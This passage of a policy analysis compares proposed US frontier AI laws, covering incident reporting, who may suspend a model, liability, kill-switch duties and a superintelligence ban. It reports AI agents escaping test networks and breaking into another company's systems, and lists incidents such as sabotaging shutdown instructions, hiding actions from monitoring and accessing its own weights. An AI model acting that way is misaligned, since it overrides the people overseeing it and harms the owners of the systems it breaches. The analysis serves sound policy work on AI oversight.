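Under the July bill, the company would first have to decide whether it had lost control of the model, which the bill doesn't define. The company could argue that its engineers could still stop the agent, but that would be a poor argument when the agent had already broken into someone else's computer. The company also couldn't rely on the incident having happened during a test, because the bill makes an exception for deception in tests designed to provoke it, but not for a loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act does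 exclude incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The company should therefore report the escape to Commerce by 3 p.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after its engineers confirmed it. If the 9 a.m. alarm gave the company enough reason to believe it had lost control of the model, the deadline would be 9 a.m. on Thursday instead. A cautious company would use the earlier time. The report would have to give the date of the incident, explain why it counts and say whether it involved internal use of the model.

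If the agent had entered a hospital's systems and put patients in immediate danger, the company would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering this. In either case, the July bill wouldn't require the company to notify the server's owner. Other laws might, but the omission is strange because the owner needs to secure its systems.

If the assessor decided that its earlier favorable report no longer held, it would have seven days to tell Commerce and the company. The company would then have seven days to propose corrections, and the assessor would have another seven to give its opinion. Commerce would receive both the proposed corrections and the opinion within 21 days after the company received the assessor's report. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise, the company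 could normally keep testing during this process.

| | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escapes | Report to Commerce within 72 hours | Report, but no bill text yet confirms the deadline |
| The network blocks the agent's attempt | Usually no report, unless it involved serious deception | Probably a report, as a near miss |
| The network has a known flaw | Company responds to the assessor's advice | Government could order the company to fix it |
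| The agent was doing AI research | Same duties as for other internal use | Further disclosure and audits |

Near-miss reporting matters most in the second case. A company might stop ten escape attempts and fail to stop the eleventh. Under the July bill, Commerce might hear only about the eleventh, although other developers could have learned from the first ten that their test networks had the same flaw.

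## Proposals from AI companies and the White House

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed federal rules for frontier models, and the White House sent Congress its own recommendations in March 2026. They differ most on who should be able to stop a dangerous model. The White House didn't address the question, OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, and Anthropic would give it to a federal judge.

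### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, asks Congress to replace burdensome state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Most of its recommendations concern children, copyright, free speech, energy costs and job training.

Only one of the White House's recommendations deals with frontier models. The White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand what these models can do and have plans for any security concerns. This recommendation appears in a list with others on electricity bills, impersonation scams and grants for small businesses, and it would put a duty on the agencies, not on developers. The White House didn't mention catastrophic risk, and it didn't recommend safety testing, audits, incident reports or a power to withdraw a model.

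It also told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. The FRONTIER Act might conflict with this advice because it would create a new official at Commerce to write rules for AI developers, though its supporters could say that Commerce is an existing agency.

The White House also said that states shouldn't regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. That is a reasonable argument for federal safety rules. But if Congress followed the framework as written, it would stop states from making safety rules for frontier developers and wouldn't make any itself.

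The framework has no legal force, and it's rather old evidence of what President Trump might sign, because the White House published it before Claude Mythos Preview, the June order on testing and the Fable 5 episode. But The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, written after the midterm elections, still describes the administration as opposed to binding AI safety mandates. The elections made Congress much less likely to displace state laws.

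### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI proposed mandatory testing on June 2, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that Congress start from the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, protect unreleased model weights and report serious incidents. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.

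OpenAI's proposal would then add a federal test. Congress would establish CAISI in law, with more money, better pay for technical staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would make the final decision and publish both CAISI's findings and its own response.

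Publication would put some pressure on a company, because few executives would want to release a model the week after a government agency warned that it could help terrorists. But a company that thought its competitors were about to overtake it might release the model anyway, and OpenAI's plan gives officials no way to stop the release.

CAISI would also have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. Companies have good reason to want this rule, since a slow agency could otherwise delay safe models for months. But the rule would let a hostile administration make the test optional by cutting CAISI's already small budget. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a certified outside evaluator to finish the work whenever CAISI missed a deadline.

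Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, liked the choice of a civilian agency. He argued that testing in mostly unclassified settings would help keep the process from turning into a licensing regime, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that most of what the plan needs, including definitions of the thresholds and organizations able to do the assessments, doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

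The blueprint's incident reporting covered only "deployed models". That wording might well have missed an incident a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. On September 9, OpenAI made a broader proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It proposes that if a model being developed or tested gets past another organization's security and accesses its protected systems, the developer should promptly notify that organization in writing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement.

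Lehane also called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI had already proposed mandatory tests in June, so the change was smaller than the article suggests.

Some coverage also overstated what OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's demands. Lehane described such an evaluation as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before using the model more widely inside the company. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't propose giving a federal official the power to stop it.

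### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with no revenue could therefore be covered if it spent enough on research, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would be exempt from most of the duties.

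Developers would publish a report on their catastrophic risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review each report and publish its own opinion, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models were. This would tell the public more than a certificate of compliance would. However, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

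On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill reflected the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the reported draft is narrower than the framework in several ways.

| | June framework | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
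| Reasons to stop or restrict a model | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people |
| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes these risks worse | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model evading its developer's controls |
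| Who could stop it | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Evaluators | Independent, possibly with shared funding or random assignment | Registered with Commerce, and paid by developers if the pay doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws | Displaced only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Displaced on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

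The harm threshold isn't unreasonable. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused about $10 billion in damage, so a model that could help someone repeat it would easily exceed the threshold. The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet, because an evaluator can show that a model could plan such an attack but usually can't show that anyone is about to try. If judges required evidence of a particular attacker, the government could rarely use the power in time.

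The list of causes also leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. It's hard to see why a judge should be unable to act if AI is the deciding factor in those cases, though Anthropic may think that is less likely.

Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could therefore wait more than five weeks to report it. A responsible evaluator would call Commerce at once, but the law should require this.

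Business Today reports that developers would also have to maintain whistleblower protections, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act lacks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said the draft was "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds that the October draft contradicts this statement. That isn't quite fair, because Anthropic had always accepted that a strong enough federal law could displace some state rules. The better criticism is that the draft may not be strong enough to meet that condition.

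### Should an official or a judge decide?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, at least temporarily, before a court reviewed the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge first. Anthropic's June framework mentioned a third option, in which the government acts immediately but the restriction ends after a set period unless a court upholds it.

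Suppose a company has released a model to the public, and on a Tuesday an evaluator discovers that a simple jailbreak makes the model guide beginners through producing a dangerous virus. The evaluator finishes its assessment at 5 p.m. on Friday and takes the full 72 hours to report, so Commerce hears about the problem at 5 p.m. on Monday. Commerce takes a day to check the finding, and government lawyers take another day to prepare a court case.

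| | Commerce decides | A judge decides | Commerce acts first, then a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | Commerce suspends the model | Lawyers start preparing the case | Commerce suspends the model |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | The model stays offline | Commerce asks for an urgent order | Commerce asks a judge to uphold the suspension |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | The company prepares for a hearing at Commerce | The judge suspends the model or refuses | The company prepares its reply |
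| The following Tuesday | The suspension continues unless Commerce lifts it | Any urgent order continues while both sides prepare for a fuller hearing | The suspension ends unless the judge has upheld it |

Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause. If Anthropic's bill allowed this, going to court first would add about two days. The evaluator's reporting period caused a longer delay, since Commerce learned of the jailbreak six days after its discovery. Congress could save more time by making evaluators report dangers immediately than by removing the need to go to court first.

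Whether two days matter depends on how bad the harm could be and how often officials make mistakes. Suppose three out of four requests concern models that really are dangerous. On each day that such a model stays online, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it to cause $10 billion in damage. The expected cost of waiting two days for a judge is then:

0.75 × 2 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $15 million per request

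The remaining quarter of requests are mistakes. If a judge catches half of them, and each mistaken suspension would otherwise last 18 days and cost $10 million a day, the expected saving is:

0.25 × 0.5 × 18 × $10 million = $22.5 million per request

With these numbers, it's worth waiting for the judge. But if the possible damage is more than $15 billion, the wait costs more than it saves, and a virus that caused a pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage. The calculation also overstates the case for court review, because it ignores the chance that a judge refuses to suspend a dangerous model.

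The third option, which lets Commerce act at once but requires a judge to decide within seven days, does better in both cases. It causes no delay at the start, and the mistakes that the judge catches last seven days instead of 18. That saves about $14 million per request, compared with a net $7.5 million for going to court first when the possible damage is $10 billion, and the advantage grows as the possible damage increases.

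Judges would also make mistakes. Few know much about virology or machine learning, so they would depend on experts chosen by the two sides. The Commerce Department could have its own experts, but only if Congress paid for them. Still, an official who has publicly called a model dangerous may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so someone else should check the decision.

The strongest reason to involve a judge is that officials could abuse the power to suspend a model. An official who wanted to punish a company could suspend its model overnight, then lift the suspension before a court ruled on it. The Fable 5 order ended before any court ruling. If officials had to defend a suspension in court within days, they would need evidence that could withstand questioning by the company's lawyers.

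A court can't intervene if Commerce protects a favored company by refusing to bring a case. Anthropic's draft makes this problem more serious because it would bar every other federal department or official from suspending a model. Congress could let a second official, such as the director of CISA, ask the court for an order if Commerce did nothing.

### The case against a frontier mandate

Opponents of a frontier safety law make four main arguments. The first is that existing law is enough. They say that hacking, fraud and murder are already crimes, that victims can sue, and that regulators of medicine, banking and aviation know their industries better than a new AI office would. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls for a light federal law that relies on existing regulators.

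This works well for familiar harms, such as those from a faulty lending model, which a bank regulator can deal with. But no industry regulator is responsible for a general model that helps someone make a virus, and a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic. A large developer might be able to pay damages for a billion-dollar accident but not for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. The White House framework would weaken that threat further by stopping states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law.

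R Street also accepts that federal law should displace some state rules, especially those on large frontier labs and models. Its position would be more convincing if it explained which existing federal agency would handle catastrophic risks from those models.

The second argument is that regulation protects large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that's 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Critics close to the White House told reporters that AI companies want rules that would preserve their dominance, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has given a similar warning.

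Exempting small developers answers much of this objection. Anthropic's thresholds would exclude almost every start-up, and Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Smaller companies could still face some costs, for example if large customers began to expect an independent evaluation from every developer. A growing company might also delay expansion to stay under a threshold. These are reasons to set the thresholds carefully and phase in the duties.

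The argument also applies, more subtly, to competition among the large companies. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If a law matches what Anthropic already does, the extra cost falls on competitors that do less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. Such rules can still be good, since a company shouldn't be able to gain an advantage by neglecting safety. But this pattern suggests Congress should ask whether current practice is good enough before making it the legal standard.

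The third argument is that officials will misuse their powers. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes this hard to dismiss. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes the administration as "fumbling toward using ever more drastic levers of state power". But Commerce and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic without a frontier safety law. A statute that required evidence, equal treatment and quick court review could give companies more protection than they have now, provided it also limited officials' use of other laws to do the same things.

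R Street also warns that heavy regulation would help China take the lead. A long wait for government approval before each release could slow American companies. Audits and incident reports would cause much less delay because a company can keep working while it completes them. They could also help the United States keep its lead if they stopped foreign spies from stealing model weights.

### What the companies would gain

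OpenAI argues for mandatory testing on safety grounds, but testing would also benefit the company. The government would learn about dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI could tell customers that an official agency had examined its model. Its competitors would have to submit to the same testing. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't gone through a recognized safety evaluation. This would protect sensitive government systems, but it could also keep some Chinese models out of a valuable market.

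OpenAI's interests differ from the public's when a test goes badly, because the public would benefit if the government could stop the release, but OpenAI would prefer to make that decision itself.

Anthropic gains most from the requirement that Commerce go to court. If Anthropic's draft bill had been law in June, Commerce would have had to convince a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Commerce would probably have lost, based on the public evidence about the jailbreak. Other companies and the customers who depend on their models would get the same protection.

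Anthropic's June framework also proposes channels for developers to report distillation of their models. Distillation can spread dangerous capabilities to companies with weaker safeguards. It also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply, so officials would need to distinguish security threats from ordinary competition.

Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors may value a single national law because it would make the companies' costs easier to predict. They may also want the companies to look responsible after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. These motives don't make a proposal wrong, but Congress should expect the companies to favor rules that suit them.

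AI companies' support may also affect which bills move forward. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, wrote that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on hold. The report doesn't show whether Anthropic found the bill too weak or too strict. Lehane has said OpenAI expects to support any law that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it isn't the one OpenAI would have written. The FRONTIER Act would be a good test of that statement because it would let the government block a model, a power OpenAI left out of its own plan.

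## Proposals for stronger federal control

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model mainly when a catastrophe is imminent. Other members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from new rights to sue over AI break-ins to a permanent ban on superintelligence. None of these proposals is law. In September President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

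The main proposals, from least to most preventive, are:

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Nothing in advance; victims could sue afterward | Courts | Proposed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release of a model whose developer refuses federal testing | Energy Department | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
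| AI Kill Switch Act | A commercial system, after certain incidents | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Release of a model that officials judge unsafe | Commerce Department, with a challenge in federal court | No text published by mid-September |
| House SAFE AI Act | A model that officials find dangerous | A new regulator in Commerce | Outline released in November |
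| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All superintelligence and, for a time, other advanced AI development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September |

### Suing over AI break-ins

Two proposed bills would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, proposed the CLAIM Act.

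The main federal hacking law already allows some lawsuits, but generally only over intentional break-ins. A company in Hugging Face's position would find it hard to sue under that law, because OpenAI apparently didn't intend its agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face could still claim that OpenAI was careless, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A new right to sue would help most if victims didn't have to prove carelessness.

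Lawsuits do not require a new agency, and a president who favors a company cannot stop them. They also make the developer pay for harm that it is usually best placed to prevent.

But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage:

- expected harm to the public: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- expected cost to the company: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

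The threat of a lawsuit gives this company a reason to spend up to $50 million to prevent the disaster, though preventing it would be worth up to $1 billion. Congress could reduce the gap by requiring insurance, since an insurer would want to inspect the company's controls. The two bills mostly avoid the problem because they deal with hacking, where a large developer can usually afford the damages.

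Liability rules would work less well against foreign developers with no American assets to seize. Open models also make it hard to decide who should pay for harm. If an anonymous criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer may be the only defendant the hospital can find. Making the developer liable would discourage careless publication, but also the release of useful open models that criminals might misuse.

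### Testing as a condition of release

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed mandatory federal testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum set in the bill.

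The Energy Department would test models in classified settings, using jailbreaks at least as effective as those it expected from real attackers. It would look for loss of control, deception, threats to infrastructure and possible use as weapons. Each participating company would get a report on the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would develop options that could include nationalization.

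The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, though it sounds like a licensing system. A developer could cooperate fully, get a terrible report and release the model the next day. But the bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so the Secretary might delay a release indefinitely by arguing that a company isn't participating until its test is complete. Congress should say how long a test can take and whether any result would block a release.

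The case for the bill is that Congress would see test results before writing permanent rules. The bill also treats publishing model weights as a release, so it would cover the open models that the White House's voluntary framework exempts.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the bill provides no new funding and that its reporting duties would inevitably grow into active regulation. The concern about regulation is weaker than it looks, because the bill openly asks the Secretary to recommend licensing rules, which Congress would have to approve. The lack of funding is a bigger problem. The Energy Department would start with more resources than CAISI, since its nuclear weapons laboratories have classified computers and experienced staff, but without new money it would have to take people away from other work.

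Collecting the weights of every frontier model would also create an attractive target for foreign spies. The bill doesn't require officials to take copies, so the Secretary could avoid this risk by testing models on the developers' own secure computers.

Some of the bill's definitions are very broad. "Loss of control" includes any case in which a system deviates from rules its designers established, so a chatbot that swore after being instructed not to would qualify. This breadth does little harm in a list of things to study, and the bill attaches no penalty to loss of control, but the definition would be a poor basis for an order to shut a model down.

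The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban on releasing models without taking part has no end date. Read literally, the bill would then require developers to join a program that no longer existed. A court would probably decide that the duty had ended too, though Congress could easily make this clear. The bill had seen no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, according to a June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

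### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large commercial developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would require companies to be able to block particular users, reduce a system's computing power, disable one capability or turn the whole system off. Officials would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger.

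The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had happened. Possible incidents include:

- a system sabotages an instruction to shut down
- it hides its actions or capabilities from monitoring
- it pursues a goal that its developer never intended
- it gains unauthorized access to its own weights
- its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage

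The first four kinds of incident can happen before anyone is hurt, and the thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. But officials couldn't shut down a model under this bill until an incident had occurred, even if tests showed that the model could help make a biological weapon.

A company that received an order would carry it out itself, preserve its records and confirm that it had complied, and officials could inspect the company to check. Broadband Breakfast puts the maximum penalty at $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

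The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop at current cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 40 million hours. A chip running at 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the total is:

40 million × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so a model will need more training compute to be covered.

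The revenue test could cause more trouble. The operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, the bill wouldn't cover it at release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. Congress could fix this by counting revenue from the company's whole line of models.

The bill also would not have covered the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. An exception for tests makes sense while an agent stays on a test network, but it should end when the agent enters somebody else's computer.

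Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and is more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety".

He is probably right about fast attacks. An agent can copy data in minutes, while officials must identify the incident and consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Requiring companies to build the controls would still help, because a company could use them before any order arrived. A government order would matter most when a company refused to act or wanted to keep earning money from a dangerous system.

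Thierer's worry about a false baseline is less convincing. Companies can still compete on safety above a legal minimum, and a company that can't turn off its own model hasn't exceeded that minimum. Misuse is a more serious concern, but requiring orders to be proportionate would at least give a company grounds to object to an excessive one.

The bill covers only companies that operate a system and offer online access to it. A company that published its model's weights and ran no service of its own would be exempt from the duty, even though its model would be the hardest to stop.

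Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help if he has to introduce it again.

### A duty of care and a power to block

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a bill that would apply earlier. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

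Under the version that Business Standard described a few days later, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The reports mentioned no penalty and didn't define "reasonable."

Courts have long used a rough formula for this. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

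cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so the developer should adopt it. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $10 million of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip it. Nobody can measure the risk of a new kind of disaster that precisely, so the developer could choose one estimate and Commerce the other, and each could defend its choice.

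Vague duties can still work. Since 1970, American employers have had a general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. To apply this duty, regulators and courts look at what the industry knows and which precautions are practical. They could do the same for AI, using the Accord's minimum standards as evidence of what developers consider practical. Unlike a fixed checklist, a general duty would also become stricter as the industry learned more, which partly answers Thierer's fear that companies will settle for a low standard.

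A rule for blocking releases has to be more precise, because a company must know in advance what would stop its product. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, also reports a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, which would be hard on CAISI's current budget.

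Thune said Congress could add guardrails against the most serious threats without hurting America's ability to stay ahead in the AI race. That is plausible if officials block only a few dangerous models, but less plausible if every developer has to wait for an overworked testing office. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The talks later stalled, reportedly over disagreements with Anthropic. In January, he and Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda. Democrats could revive the draft, but they would still need votes from Republicans such as Cruz and Thune to overcome a filibuster.

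Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who watched a model during training could find a problem months before a test at the end of training would.

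The federal government already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. These inspectors can grow too sympathetic to the people they see every day, so the nuclear regulator limits how long they stay at one plant. An AI regulator could also limit how long its inspectors stay at one company.

It would also need much more money. Ten evaluators at each of five companies, at $300,000 a year each including overhead, would cost $15 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole budget. Congress could charge the companies fees, but it should set them in law so that a company couldn't threaten to withhold payment after a bad report.

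Virginia Democrat Mark Warner has proposed a separate SAFE AI Act in the Senate, as part of the AI framework he released in July. His bill would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software designed to get around AI safety controls. The ban would apply to people who sell jailbreaks, whom most of the other bills don't cover. It would need an exception for researchers, since developers rely on them to find weaknesses in safeguards.

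### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

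A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Supporters of a ban argue that other controls could fail when people need them most, because a system much more capable than its operators might avoid a shutdown, and fines or lawsuits would be useless after humanity had lost control. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to stop or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including an OpenAI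 safety researcher, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

To enforce a ban, a court needs a definition of superintelligence, and the definition changed between the two announcements. The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The release for the introduced bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

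That change makes a big difference to existing systems. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Brockman had a commercial reason to make the claim, but a prosecutor could quote it in court.

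| System | First summary | Introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program | Not covered, because it does one thing | Not covered |
| GPT-6 Astra, compared with an average adult | Probably covered | Arguably covered |
| GPT-6 Astra, compared with the best expert in each field | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |

The answer for Astra depends mostly on which humans the court compares it with. Suppose a court lists 100 intellectual tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 70 of them but the best specialist at only 10. The model exceeds human performance in most tasks only if the court compares it with the average adult. If a court chose that comparison, companies could be breaking the law on the day it took effect because of models that millions of people already use.

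The second part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger much better than the first part does, but nobody can safely test for that ability directly. Prosecutors would have to build a case from smaller abilities, such as hacking and avoiding shutdown, and experts would disagree about whether these together amounted to the larger one.

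Crowell & Moring describes the bill's definition differently, listing criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure computers and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These look more like the dangerous capabilities that the sponsors want the new department to monitor and remove. If any one of them were enough, existing systems would qualify, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into secure computers.

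The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, so a court could strike down the ban if its definition is unclear. The Risk Evaluation Act has a narrower definition that Sanders and Casar could adapt. It covers only AI that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Congress should also say whether "people" means average adults or leading experts.

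The sponsors could reply that the pause matters more at first and has a clear numerical threshold. But that threshold is low enough to affect companies far smaller than OpenAI, since 10^25 operations cost about $17 million at the H100 price used earlier. A president who disliked the new department could also leave it short of staff and keep the pause going for years, while one who disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the jobs quickly and approving weak rules.

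The other main objection is that China could continue while American developers stopped. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. Chip controls could slow foreign developers but can't guarantee that everyone stops, and the American pause would start before any agreement existed. A ban by one country makes most sense to people who think superintelligence would be about as dangerous in American hands as in Chinese ones. People who mainly fear that China will get it first would need the agreement to come before the pause.

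The Associated Press report in Fortune described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. Democratic control will make a hearing easier to get, but many Democrats prefer narrower bills. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has proposed a similar framework that would also ban AI systems from designing more capable AI systems.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act on the same subject. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, writes that it would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until the government had safeguards in place. The ban would cover an ability that could make AI progress very hard to control, but not every system that outperforms people. Like Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, the bill would need a clear test for how much human involvement is enough.

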